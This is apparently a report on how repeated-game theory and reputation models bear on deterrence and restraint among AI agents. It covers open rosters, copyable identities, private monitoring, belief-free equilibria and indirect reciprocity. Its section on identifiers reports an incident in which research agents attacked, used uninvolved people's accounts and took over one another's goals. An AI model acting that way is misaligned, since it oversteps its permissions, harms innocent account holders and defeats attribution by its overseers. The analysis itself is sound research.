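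Dam goes further in a preprint, asking what an agent should do when it can never be sure it knows everyone nearby. The agent has located one other agent and can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. If nobody else acts, what the agent knows about the located one determines the best choice. This choice is the closed-roster answer, because Dam calls a list of agents a closed roster when everyone knows it is complete. When the roster is open, an unseen agent may attack the deciding agent, strike the located one, or help the deciding agent survive, and its behaviour may depend on the deciding agent's choice.

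Dam's main example concerns a known aggressor that will attack in every step after the first. The deciding agent survives a quiet step with probability 0.9. Each attack by the aggressor destroys the agent with probability 0.99, and each strike by the agent destroys the aggressor with probability 0.9. Over three steps, including the first, the agent is present at the start of 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does not. Striking is better by 0.72 steps if nobody else acts.

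Striking does worst when unseen agents would destroy the aggressor anyway, then attack the deciding agent if it struck and protect it if it didn't. In that case, striking loses almost 0.9 steps compared with not striking. If this case has probability w, striking is no worse than not striking as long as (1 − w) × 0.72 is at least w × 0.9, which means w is at most about 0.445.

In general, the closed-roster answer remains best under every belief about unseen agents exactly when the probability that any of them acts is at most

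m / (m + a(n − 1)),

where m is the answer's advantage if none of them acts, a is the chance of surviving a quiet step, and n is the number of later steps. The formula has the same form as the one for tolerated doubt.

The threshold depends strongly on whether unseen agents might help:

| Later steps | Threshold for striking the aggressor | Threshold if unseen agents never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
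| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

Over two hundred steps, an agent gains only about 7 steps of survival by striking if nobody else acts, because with a 0.9 chance of surviving each step it seldom lasts long anyway. But an unseen protector could keep it alive for the whole period, and losing that protection could shorten its survival by almost 180 steps. The threshold hardly changes without help, so its fall towards zero comes entirely from the possibility of nearly perfect help.

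Distance also raises the threshold. If no unseen agent's response can affect the deciding agent until five steps later, the threshold over six steps is 0.768 instead of 0.398. Dam argues that an agent can never be certain of such a delay, because it may have missed another agent nearby. On a computer network, where messages arrive almost at once, distance would give even less protection.

These results assume an agent that cares only about how long it survives, not about what else it might gain by attacking, its owner's interests or a norm. They also cover every possible belief about unseen agents. An agent that has good reason to think unseen agents would punish an attack, or would ignore it, can work out its best choice, and the threshold doesn't apply to it.

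Dam writes that the results "recommend no course." Above the threshold, some belief would favour a course other than striking, but that does not show that striking is wrong. The same limit applies to advice to hold back, because the threshold for every course is below one half if nothing restricts what unseen agents may do. The exception is an agent that knows every other course would destroy it.

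Unseen witnesses could punish an attacker that its victim can't, which favours restraint, but a strike can also protect the attacker by accident. In one of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks it first. A strong enemy then expects the striker to be gone already and attacks someone else. The striker can expect to last 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing.

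### Names that agents can drop or copy

An identifier, such as an account, a password or a digital signature, links an agent's current actions to its past ones. For deterrence to work, the identifier must also link the agent to something it would mind losing.

The July incident shows how weak identifiers could be in 2026, even inside a leading AI company. OpenAI reports that many of its research agents shared a credential for an internal service by design, so nobody could tell from the credential alone which agent had used the service. OpenAI removed the credential from new research work in early July, before the attack. During the attack, the agents used uninvolved people's accounts, so tracing an action to an account could lead to someone innocent. This evidence comes from one company's test environment, and agents sold to customers may have better identifiers.

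An attack may not have a single culprit. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents divided the work among themselves and sometimes took over one another's goals. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A victim would not normally have such access to the other side's records.

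If an agent can change its name freely, the threat of permanent war against its old name won't deter it from attacking. In the base game, it could attack, take a new name, and be treated as a peaceful newcomer. Doing this every period would earn it 5.3 per period, or 53 in total.

This can be deterred only if an agent loses something by taking a new name. If it strikes once, loses c when it takes a new name in the next period and is peaceful from then on, it gets 5.3 + 0.9 × (10 − c). This is no more than 10 only if c is at least about 4.8, nearly half the value of lasting peace. The loss could come from a deposit that the agent forfeits if it attacks, or from a trial period in which others treat newcomers badly. If newcomers get only 0.3 per period during the trial, as in war, it has to last eleven periods. Honest newcomers would have to go through it too, because nobody can tell them from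 attackers with new names.

Copying an agent causes a different problem, because the victim may be unable to tell which copy attacked. Suppose ten copies leave identical traces and are equally likely to have attacked. A victim that is certain one of them did it can be only 10 percent sure about any particular copy, so it will never retaliate if it requires 75 percent confidence. Retaliating against all ten makes sense if they work for the same owner and that owner's loss matters to them, but if they work for ten different owners, it punishes nine innocent ones.

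A copy may also be hard to deter because it is likely to be shut down soon. Restraint in the base game requires a discount factor of at least 0.86. If the discounting comes entirely from the risk of shutdown, a copy that cares only about its own future can't be deterred once that risk exceeds 14 percent per period. Threatening its owner may still work if the victim can identify the owner and the copy cares about the owner's losses.

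Better identifiers would help with all of this, but Baliga and colleagues' results suggest two risks. Attackers have more reason to impersonate an agent with a clear and trusted identifier, so the identifier has to be hard to forge. And if agents can remove their identifiers before attacking, victims may come to trust only evidence that includes an identifier and respond less to other evidence, as with the rare conclusive trace.

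## Not seeing the same events

Even when there is only one possible attacker, the two sides may disagree about whether an attack took place. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example that George Stigler described in 1964. Several firms have agreed to keep prices high, and each sees only its own sales. When a firm's sales fall, it can't tell whether a rival has secretly cut its price or demand has dropped by chance, and the rival doesn't know that the firm has reason to be suspicious. An AI agent whose job fails may likewise be unable to tell whether it was sabotaged or the server was overloaded.

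In games with what economists call *private monitoring*, each agent sees only its own noisy signal of what the others did. In *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Kandori (2001) attributes the difficulty of these games to the lack of information shared by all the players.

### Why nobody answers the first sign of harm

Suppose that after each period of the base game, each agent gets a private signal of whether the other struck. Signals are wrong 1 percent of the time, the two agents' errors are independent, and the agents learn nothing more from their payoffs. Both plan to play grim trigger, so both are certain to be peaceful in the first period.

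Now A sees a sign that B struck. Because B was certain to be peaceful, A knows that the sign is an error. B's own sign is 99 percent likely to have shown peace, in which case B will be peaceful again in the second period. A does better by ignoring the sign, because it then gets about 9.0 from then on, compared with about 8.0 if it follows its plan and goes to war. (The 9.0 is less than 10 because later false alarms may still end the peace.)

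B can foresee this. If A is going to ignore a sign of harm, B can strike in the first period and get 5.3 instead of 1 without starting a war. A can reason the same way about B, so neither agent is certain to be peaceful, and the plan fails.

Wolitzky proves this for a two-period game. In the first period the agents play a prisoner's dilemma. In the second they both gain by choosing the same action, and one of the two matches is better than the other. If signals are independent and sometimes wrong, both agents defect in the first period of every *strict* equilibrium, meaning one in which an agent would lose by changing its strategy. Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 1991 that the problem persists when a game repeats forever. His result covers agents that never randomise and that behave the same after any two histories from which they would infer the same thing about the other agent. In a game like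 the base game, where mutual attack is the only single-period equilibrium, such agents attack in every period.

More accurate signs don't help unless they are perfect. If an agent was certain there would be no attack, an error is a better explanation for a sign of one, even if errors happen only once in a million periods.

### What a shared signal changes

Suppose instead that both agents read the same log, which misreports each agent's action 1 percent of the time. When the log reports a strike, attacking is each agent's best reply even if both are sure the report is wrong, because each knows that the other has read it and is about to attack. The threat of war is now credible, and it deters strikes because keeping the peace is worth about 8.9 to an agent and striking about 8.1.

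The log also lets the agents end a war together, by agreeing to fight for a fixed number of periods after each alarm. In this example, the shortest war that deters is sixteen periods, and limiting wars to that length raises the value of the arrangement from 8.9 to 9.1. Agents with private signs can't easily coordinate an end to the war. If A starts a sixteen-period war over a false alarm, B sees an unprovoked attack and starts counting one period later, so they disagree about when the war should end.

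### Starting with some doubt

The argument against retaliation assumed that both agents were certain to hold back at first. Tadashi Sekiguchi showed in 1997 that they can do better if each starts with some doubt about the other. *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) extended his approach to all prisoner's dilemmas and to more than two players. Before the first period, each agent secretly chooses at random between the grim trigger and attacking in every period. A sign of harm is then informative, because the other agent may be attacking on purpose.

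In the base game with 1 percent errors, each agent must choose the grim trigger with probability 0.74. At this probability, starting peacefully has the same expected payoff as attacking, so each agent is willing to randomise. If A starts peacefully and sees a sign of peace, it is about 99 percent sure that B will be peaceful in the next period. If A sees a sign of harm instead, it puts that probability at only 3 percent and attacks.

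A also retaliates after a long peace, when it is clear that B did not choose to attack in every period. A sign of harm then is probably either A's own error or the result of B having had a false alarm one period earlier and gone to war over it. These are about equally likely, so A gives B a 49 percent chance of being peaceful in the next period. A needs that chance to be 74 percent to stay peaceful, so it attacks.

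Under this arrangement, both agents start peacefully only 55 percent of the time, and the first false alarm leads to permanent war. Each agent gets about 6.8 in total on average, compared with 9.1 under the shared log.

Bhaskar and Obara show how to recover most of the loss when errors are rare. One method is a public coin toss that occasionally cancels everything that has happened and restarts the game. Restarting the base game with a probability of about 2.2 percent per period raises the total to about 8.7. The restarts end wars, but they also weaken the incentive to hold back now, because future peace depends less on what the agents do today. An agent is therefore willing to start peacefully only if the other is very likely to do so, and the opening probability of attack drops from 26 to about 5 percent. This method requires both agents to see the coin toss. Without a public coin toss,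 the agents can get a similar effect by dividing the periods among several separate games, but only if they are very patient.

Agents don't need to randomise if their errors often coincide. In the base game, A's false alarms would have to coincide with B's about 27 percent of the time for the grim trigger to work from a peaceful start. Bhaskar and Obara prove that it cannot do so when errors are independent.

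*Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, by Mailath and Morris, examines the case where private signals almost always agree, which economists call *almost-public* monitoring. An agent that sees an alarm can then expect the other to have seen it too. According to Wolitzky's summary, strict equilibria under a public signal roughly survive the change to almost-public monitoring if strategies depend only on a limited number of recent periods. This result doesn't cover the grim trigger, because a single alarm then affects what agents do in every later period.

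Two AI agents that run on the same model and read the same log may often misread it in the same way, which would help keep the peace. But copies of one model often chose differently in Chupilkin's experiment, so their errors may also differ.

### Agents that need not guess what the other saw

In 2002, Michele Piccione found a very different solution, as did Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in a separate paper. In a *belief-free equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is a best reply whatever the other has seen, so neither has to form a belief about the other's signals.

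Ely and Välimäki's version resembles tit-for-tat with some randomness. In the base game with 1 percent errors, it works as follows:

- An agent that is being peaceful stays peaceful after a sign of peace. After a sign of harm, it switches to attacking with probability 0.78.
- An agent that is attacking continues after a sign of harm. After a sign of peace, it returns to being peaceful with probability 0.54.

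These probabilities make the other agent always indifferent between attacking and staying peaceful. Attacking a peaceful agent gains 4.3 immediately and loses 4.3 on average later. Staying peaceful towards an attacking agent loses 3 immediately and gains 3 on average later. Since an agent gains nothing by departing from the strategy, it is willing to punish even a sign that it knows to be false.

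The following totals are for the base game with errors of 1 percent.

| Arrangement | Total for each agent |
|---|---|
| Shared log, permanent war after an alarm | 8.9 |
| Shared log, sixteen-period war after an alarm | 9.1 |
| Private signs, random start | 6.8 |
| Private signs, random start and public restarts | 8.7 |
| Private signs, belief-free strategy | 9.6 |

The belief-free strategy does best because wars under it are usually short. Agents with a shared log could use it too, so the table doesn't show that private signs are better. In the base game, the strategy works only if signs are wrong no more than about 2.5 percent of the time. Above that rate, even retaliating after every sign of harm would not offset the gain from a strike.

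Takuo Sugaya later proved a folk theorem for very general kinds of private monitoring, without communication between the agents. So private signals alone don't, in principle, rule out restraint among sufficiently patient agents. But *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) calls the strategies in the proof excessively complicated and notes that they require almost complete patience. Agents would find it hard to arrive at such strategies independently.

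There are also doubts about whether real agents would play belief-free strategies. Wolitzky points out that an agent using one responds to information it knows is irrelevant. V. Bhaskar, George Mailath and Stephen Morris examined what happens when each agent's payoffs also vary slightly from period to period for private reasons. Suppose an attack is worth 0.01 more than usual to A today. If A was otherwise indifferent, this small gain should decide what it does, regardless of the sign it saw yesterday. But if the sign no longer affects A's behaviour, B has no reason to fear retaliation. Equilibria that disappear under such small variations are not *purifiable*. Wolitzky says belief-free equilibria may not be purifiable, and that theorists don't yet fully understand the issue.

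Small differences in the other agent's behavior are also a problem. If B answers a sign of harm with probability 0.75 instead of 0.78, A strictly gains by striking in the first period. If B uses 0.80, A strictly prefers peace. The equilibrium thus requires exact probabilities, but an indifferent agent loses nothing by changing its own, so no agent has a reason to maintain them. A developer could program an AI agent to use the right probabilities, but would have no reason to keep them.

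### Telling one another what they saw

Agents that can communicate may be able to make their private signals public. In models by Olivier Compte and by Michihiro Kandori and Matsushima, the agents publicly report their signals after each period, and the reports determine whether a punishment starts. Everyone hears the same reports, so the agents can start and end punishments together.

The agents must also have a reason to report honestly. An attacker would want to deny seeing anything wrong, and a victim might keep quiet to avoid a war. Kandori and Matsushima's solution is to make each agent's future payoff independent of its own report, so that it has nothing to gain by lying. This works only if, for any pair of agents, the other agents' signals are good enough to detect a deviation by either one and to identify which of the two deviated. A victim and its attacker therefore need at least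 one witness for this method.

An agent that is indifferent between lying and telling the truth has no incentive to be truthful, which is the same weakness as in belief-free equilibria. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024) studies equilibria in which an agent loses at least a fixed amount by taking the wrong action or by sending a false report that would affect what happens next. It gives conditions under which a folk theorem still holds. These conditions concern what all the agents' reports jointly reveal, and are weaker than Kandori and Matsushima's.

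Requiring strict incentives can limit how harsh a punishment is, because the punished agent must also strictly prefer to go along with it. This isn't a problem in the base game, where an agent under attack loses 3 in that period if it doesn't fight back. Strict incentives make these equilibria more robust to small changes in payoffs or beliefs, so they seem a better basis for restraint than indifference. But they require a channel that all the agents can hear.

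*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies these ideas to companies that agree to tell one another about security breaches. All of them would be better off with full disclosure, but each would prefer to hide its own breaches, and none can check whether another's report is complete. Naghizadeh and Liu show that patient companies can sustain disclosure if an outside body publishes noisy ratings of each one's honesty, or if the companies have a platform where they report their own assessments of one another.

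Price-fixing cartels give some indirect evidence that firms need shared information to collude. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) cites research on cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members went to great lengths to share their sales figures and also bought from one another to shift profits. They presumably would not have gone to this trouble if private sales figures had been enough to keep the cartels going.

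If agents can talk only to their neighbours in a network, the shape of the network matters. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) assumes that each agent sees only its neighbours' actions and sends messages only to them. Under these assumptions, a folk theorem holds if and only if the network is *2-connected*, which means that removing any one agent leaves the rest connected. A ring is 2-connected, but a line is not, and neither is a star, in which everyone communicates through a central hub. This is probably because an agent that all news must pass through could suppress or alter reports of its own attacks. Agents that all rely on one company's messaging service may have the same weakness.

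### Why size hurts

In a large group, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice, or may not recognise a partner it has met before. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that restraint is possible even then. In his model, agents are paired at random each period and see only what their current partner does. Each agent stays peaceful until a partner attacks it, then attacks every later partner. Attacks then spread until they reach the whole group, including the original attacker, so no agent has to identify who started it.

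The threat is weaker than in a fixed pair because an attacker can exploit new partners before the contagion reaches them. With the base game's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the threat fails to deter attacks even in a group of four. An agent that attacks from the start gets about 12.3 in total, more than the 10 from lasting peace. Deterrence would need a discount factor of about 0.93 with four agents and about 0.98 with a hundred. The required discount factor rises so little because the contagion spreads almost exponentially.

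Another problem is that very patient agents may hold back from punishing an attack because the punishment is so harsh. Wolitzky notes that such an agent, after meeting an attacker, may prefer to stay peaceful for a while to slow the contagion.

Contagion also allows a single member that attacks no matter what to end the peace. One such agent among a hundred would draw nearly everyone into the war within about ten periods. Because the agents are anonymous, the others can't avoid or exclude it. Agents that expect such a member in the group have little future peace to protect, and so little reason not to attack in the meantime.

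In other large groups, agents see only a noisy total, such as the overall load on shared computers, and one agent's conduct hardly changes it. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure how little the signals reveal with a concept from computer science called *differential privacy*. Signals are differentially private if a change in one agent's action can change the probability of any event E by only a small amount:

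P(E after the change) ≤ e^ε × P(E before) + γ,

where ε and γ are small numbers. Pai and colleagues prove that if both are small enough for a given discount factor, every equilibrium of the repeated game consists of approximate single-period equilibria. For agents with the base game's payoffs, this means attacking almost all the time.

Deterrence again requires a strike to raise the chance of permanent war by about 68 percentage points. Suppose the agents see only the total number of strikes, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 strikes. One more strike then changes the probability of any collective response by at most 4 percentage points. The threat would deter strikes only if the standard deviation were about half a strike or less.

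A large number of agents does not by itself make signals differentially private. If an agent deletes a rival's files, the rival gets a strong signal of it no matter how many other agents there are. The theorem is more relevant to diffuse harm, where each agent takes slightly too much of a shared resource and no particular victim notices.

Patience can make up for poor signals to some extent. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit that holds for both public and private monitoring. Wolitzky's lecture summarises it as

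gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ),

where δ is the discount factor. Detectability measures how strongly a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. The payoff variance is the variation in an agent's payoff per period while everyone follows the equilibrium. It matters because signals can create incentives only if later payoffs depend on them.

For a strike in the base game, if signs are wrong 1 percent of the time, the formula requires the agent's payoff to have a standard deviation of at least about 0.15, which is possible in a mostly peaceful relationship. If signs are wrong 40 percent of the time, the minimum rises to about 3.5. Payoffs can vary that much only if the agents fight often, so lasting restraint is impossible.

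Acting faster may not give software agents an advantage, because it may leave unchanged the ratio that matters in Sugaya and Wolitzky's result, detectability divided by 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor. Faster agents discount less between moves, which lowers 1 − δ. But if they observe a continuous stream of noisy data, each shorter period also contains less information, which lowers detectability.

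### How people handle private signals

From theory alone, we would expect people to cooperate much less when their signals are private. Aoyagi and colleagues tested this with 206 participants who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Each game had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. Under perfect monitoring, participants saw their partner's actual choice. In the other two conditions, each choice produced a signal that was wrong 10 percent of the time. Participants saw both signals under public monitoring, but only the signal about their partner under private monitoring. Expected payoffs were the same in all three conditions.

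The table gives percentages. The first two rows are from the last four games of each session, when the participants had some experience, and the last two rows are estimates of the strategies they used.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65 | 73 | 61 |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46 | 58 | 46 |
| Strategies that tolerate a bad signal | 33 | 48 | 51 |
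| Strategies that always defect | 31 | 19 | 27 |

Private signals did not reduce cooperation compared with perfect monitoring. Partners also chose the same action more often than by chance, 66 percent of the time under private monitoring and 72 percent under perfect monitoring.

The participants adapted by becoming more tolerant. Under perfect monitoring, the most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-tat and the grim trigger, both of which punish a single defection. Under private monitoring, the most common one kept a tally of good and bad signals and defected when the tally fell below zero. The next most common was a version of the grim trigger that waited for three bad signals in a row before defecting.

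The players don't seem to have been playing the simplest belief-free equilibrium. It predicts that people will cooperate more often after a good signal than after a bad one, by about 29 percentage points under perfect monitoring and 37 under public and private monitoring. The actual differences were 35 points under perfect monitoring, 25 under public and 30 under private. People responded less to signals when they were noisy, whereas the equilibrium predicts that they would respond more.

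Tolerating bad signals carried little risk in this experiment because the temptation to defect was mild. The gain from defecting was only 0.36 times the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, compared with about 6.1 times in the base game. With perfect monitoring, cooperation could be an equilibrium in the laboratory game at any discount factor above 0.26, compared with 0.86 in the base game. An agent that waits for three bad signals may do well against a partner with little to gain from defecting, but in the base game it would suffer several damaging strikes before it responded. The participants also saw the full record of choices and signals after each game, which agents on a network might never see.

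People did much worse in groups with changing partners. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, who compared fixed pairs with groups of 6 and 14 in which partners changed at random every round. The groups failed to sustain cooperation even where contagion could in theory have supported it. In later experiments, Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found that cooperation with changing partners was fragile and possible only in very small groups.

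The LLM agents in Chupilkin's and Payne's experiments could see what their opponents had done. Their readiness to attack is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to an unclear sign of harm, including whether they would tolerate it as the human participants did.

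## Reputation when agents keep separate opinions

Bystanders can punish an attacker without fighting it, by refusing to help it later. *Indirect reciprocity* is cooperation that rests on this threat. Agents help those who have treated others well and refuse to help those who have not. This doesn't depend on the same two agents meeting again, so it suits large populations where partners keep changing. But it requires agents to form opinions of one another. Under private monitoring, agents disagree about what happened, but when the rules are not common knowledge, they may disagree about whether an act was justified even if they agree about what happened.

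### Judging a refusal

Theorists usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. Two agents meet at random, and one of them, the donor, can give up an amount c so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. Observers then judge the donor good or bad. When that agent later needs help, only donors that think it is good will help. In the examples below, c is 1 and b is 5.

The same threat can deter attacks. In the base game, an agent that strikes a peaceful opponent gains 4.3 in that period if the victim doesn't fight back. If the strike also leads a third party to refuse the attacker help worth 5, the attacker loses more than it gains.

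Refusing to help has an advantage over war as a punishment, because the punisher keeps what it would have given up by helping. But a selfish agent would refuse too, so observers need a way to tell punishment from selfishness.

A *first-order* rule judges donors only by whether they helped. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the best-known one, image scoring, in 1998. A *second-order* rule also considers the recipient's reputation, and a *third-order* rule adds the donor's own earlier reputation. The four norms in the table all count helping a good agent as good and refusing one as bad, but they differ on how to judge donors who help or refuse a bad agent.

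| Norm | Helping a bad agent | Refusing a bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring (first-order) | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good |
| Stern Judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched the third-order norms in the mid-2000s. Such a norm states what a donor should do in each of four situations (donor good or bad, recipient good or bad) and how observers should judge helping and refusing in each, which allows 4,096 combinations. Eight of them, now called the *leading eight*, lead to almost full cooperation when errors are rare and resist invasion by any rare strategy. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list four principles that the eight share:

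- Good agents help good agents, and stay good by doing so.
- An agent that refuses a good agent becomes bad.
- A good agent can refuse a bad one and stay good.
- A bad agent can become good again by helping a good one.

Justified punishment is the principle that lets a good agent refuse to help a bad one. The eight norms differ only in how they judge a good agent that helps a bad one, a bad agent that helps a bad one, and a bad agent that refuses to help a bad one. Each judgement can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Only Simple Standing and Stern Judging ignore the donor's own reputation.

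### When everyone shares one opinion

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed *public assessment*, under which all agents hold the same opinion of each agent at any time. For this case, Glynatsi and colleagues derive exact conditions for a norm to be stable. Let Δv be the long-run difference in payoff between having a good reputation and a bad one. Wherever the norm tells a donor to help,

[P(good after helping) − P(good after refusing)] × Δv > c

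must hold, and wherever it tells a donor to refuse, the left side must be less than c.

Under a second-order norm, observers judge an agent afresh each time it acts as a donor, so each reputation affects one turn as a recipient on average. If donors help good agents and refuse bad ones, the value of a good reputation over a bad one, Δv, equals the benefit of being helped, b. With b = 5 and observers assigning the wrong mark 1 percent of the time, helping a good agent brings a reputational gain of (0.99 − 0.01) × 5 = 4.9, well above the 1 that the donor gives up by helping. Refusing a bad agent rather than helping it doesn't affect a donor's reputation under Simple Standing and improves it under Stern Judging, so donors are willing to refuse.

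Under Scoring, a donor who refuses to help a bad agent saves c = 1 but loses 4.9 in reputation, so no donor wants to punish. For donors to help good recipients and refuse bad ones, the reputation loss from refusing would have to be greater than c for good recipients and less than c for bad ones, but it is the same for both.

For Stern Judging, the condition under public assessment comes to

b/c > 1 / [(1 − ε)(1 − μₑ)(1 − 2μ)],

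where ε is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help, μₑ is the chance that a donor tries to help and fails, and μ is the chance of a wrong mark. If all three are 10 percent, help must be worth about 1.54 times its cost. Even if half of all refusals pass for help and nothing else goes wrong, a ratio above 2 is enough. Shared opinions thus make the norm very tolerant of errors.

Longer-lasting reputations can make up for acts that nobody sees. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, assume that observers see an act only with probability q and otherwise leave the donor's reputation unchanged. The conditions for stability are the same as when every act is seen, because each act is only q times as likely to affect the donor's reputation, but any reputation it earns lasts 1/q times as long.

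This cancellation depends on patience. Suppose an agent needs help worth 5 once per period and has the base game's discount factor of 0.9. If observers see it strike, it loses its good reputation until they next see it behave well. The expected loss from striking is then 4.5 when observers see every act, 4.1 when they see half and 2.4 when they see a tenth. The gain from striking is 4.3, so the agent is no longer deterred when observers see only half of all acts.

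Unknown reputations hinder cooperation more than unseen acts do, even when agents are patient. In Kim and Murase's other model, the donor and the observers can identify the recipient's reputation only with probability q. Full cooperation requires helping recipients whose reputation is unknown, so a bad agent still gets help whenever nobody can identify it. The condition becomes b/c > 1/q if observers make no errors, so if reputations can be identified only a quarter of the time, help must be worth more than four times its cost. Kim and Murase find that norms under which donors harm bad agents at a cost to themselves, instead of just refusing to help them, can support cooperation at lower benefit-to-cost ratios.

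### How one misjudgement spreads

Under *private assessment*, each agent forms its own opinion of every other agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) explains that these opinions diverge when agents see different interactions or when one of them misreads an interaction. The opinions then diverge further, because agents who disagree about another agent also judge its later interactions differently.

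Suppose A, B and C follow Stern Judging and start with good opinions of one another.

1. C helps B, but A misreads this and marks C as bad.
2. A gets a chance to help C and refuses. A considers this justified, but B and C think C is good, so they mark A as bad.
3. B gets a chance to help A and refuses. C approves. A thinks itself good, so it now marks B as bad too.

After one error, A thinks B and C deserve no help, and B and C think the same of A, even though none of them has, in its own view, broken the norm. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) illustrates the first steps of this process with a similar example.

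The divide is stable under Stern Judging. If C helps B again, A sees one agent it considers bad helping another and thinks no better of C. Under Simple Standing, A would mark C as good, because that rule always counts helping as good. A would then help C at the next chance, and B and C would think well of A again.

In a large population, the effect of Stern Judging can be worked out from how often two observers agree. They give a donor the same mark if they agree about the recipient and neither makes an error. If a is the share of opinions on which two observers agree, e is the error rate and d = 2e(1 − e) is the chance that exactly one of them errs, the share after everyone has acted once more is

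a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d.

This equals a only when a is one half, which is how often two observers would agree if each tossed a coin to decide. With an error rate of 1 percent, agreement falls from 100 to 75 percent after each agent has acted about 17 times, and it keeps falling towards 50 percent. A lower error rate slows the decline but doesn't change this limit.

### Which norms survive private opinions

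Fujimoto and Ohtsuki analysed all 16 second-order norms under private assessment. A norm passes their test if a small group following any other norm earns less than the majority does. Only three can pass: Simple Standing, Shunning and the norm that marks everyone as bad.

Stern Judging fails at any error rate and any ratio of benefit to cost. Half the population thinks well of a typical follower, the same share that thinks well of an agent that never helps anyone. Agents that never help therefore receive as much help as everyone else without giving any.

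With an error rate e, Simple Standing produces a cooperation rate of about 1 − 2e, or 98 percent when e is 1 percent. Only about 2 percent of observers think well of a typical agent that never helps. Disagreements rarely spread, because two observers with different opinions of a recipient still agree that a donor who helps it is good.

Simple Standing is stable only if the benefit of help is neither too small nor too large compared with its cost. When errors occur 10 percent of the time, it is stable at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 but not at 1.1 or 20. Scoring can invade it at low ratios, and the norm that marks everyone as good can invade it at high ratios. Shunning is stable over a narrower range and is of little use, because its followers hardly ever help when errors are rare.

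Simulations by Christian Hilbe and colleagues in 2018 were less encouraging. The leading eight norms, including Simple Standing, failed to sustain cooperation when opinions were private and noisy. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to how the two studies tested the norms. They asked whether a small group of newcomers earns less on average than the rest of the population, while Hilbe and colleagues looked at the chance that newcomers eventually take over a finite population, which also depends on luck. A norm can therefore pass the first test and still be replaced. For AI agents whose owners often switch strategies, the simulations may be the better guide.

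Replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores may slow the spread of disagreement. Suppose A refuses C only if at least two of its last three observations of C were bad. If observations are wrong 1 percent of the time, A will misjudge a blameless C about 0.03 percent of the time. Some people in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment did something similar by keeping a tally of good and bad signals.

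But less sensitive scores also weaken the punishment for real offences. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) lets both reputations and the amount of help vary continuously. Cooperation then requires a higher benefit-to-cost ratio if reputations respond weakly to behaviour or help responds weakly to reputations. The leading eight also recover from a single disagreement at different speeds, depending mainly on how a good agent is judged for helping a bad one. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki object that models of this type allow only small changes in strategy, so they don't test whether agents that never help can invade directly.

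Tolerant norms may also do worse when behaviour changes the payoffs. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a shared resource that cooperation restores, and selfishness becomes more profitable when the resource is plentiful. Tolerant norms did well when the resource was fixed and scarce, but only strictly discriminating norms survived once behaviour could change it. Agents in the same group shared their opinions, so strict norms didn't face the disagreements that make Stern Judging fail.

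### Judging from a sample of past acts

Agents can also look at a partner's past actions instead of relying on reputations. In *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin 2018), strangers play a prisoner's dilemma after each has seen a few of the other's past actions, drawn at random from its whole history. A small share of the population follows fixed strategies regardless of payoffs, and even a tiny share is enough to destroy cooperation that rests on contagion or on belief-free strategies.

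Whether cooperation is possible depends on when defection is most tempting. If an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, the only equilibrium is for everyone to always defect, however many actions agents observe. A bad record is a sign that an agent will defect again, so partners have less to gain by defecting against it than against a cooperator. A constant defector would thus get better treatment than a cooperator, so cooperation can't last.

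Cooperation can last if agents see at least two of a partner's past actions and the gain from defecting rather than cooperating is larger against a defector than against a cooperator. Agents cooperate if they see no defections, sometimes defect if they see one, and always defect if they see two or more.

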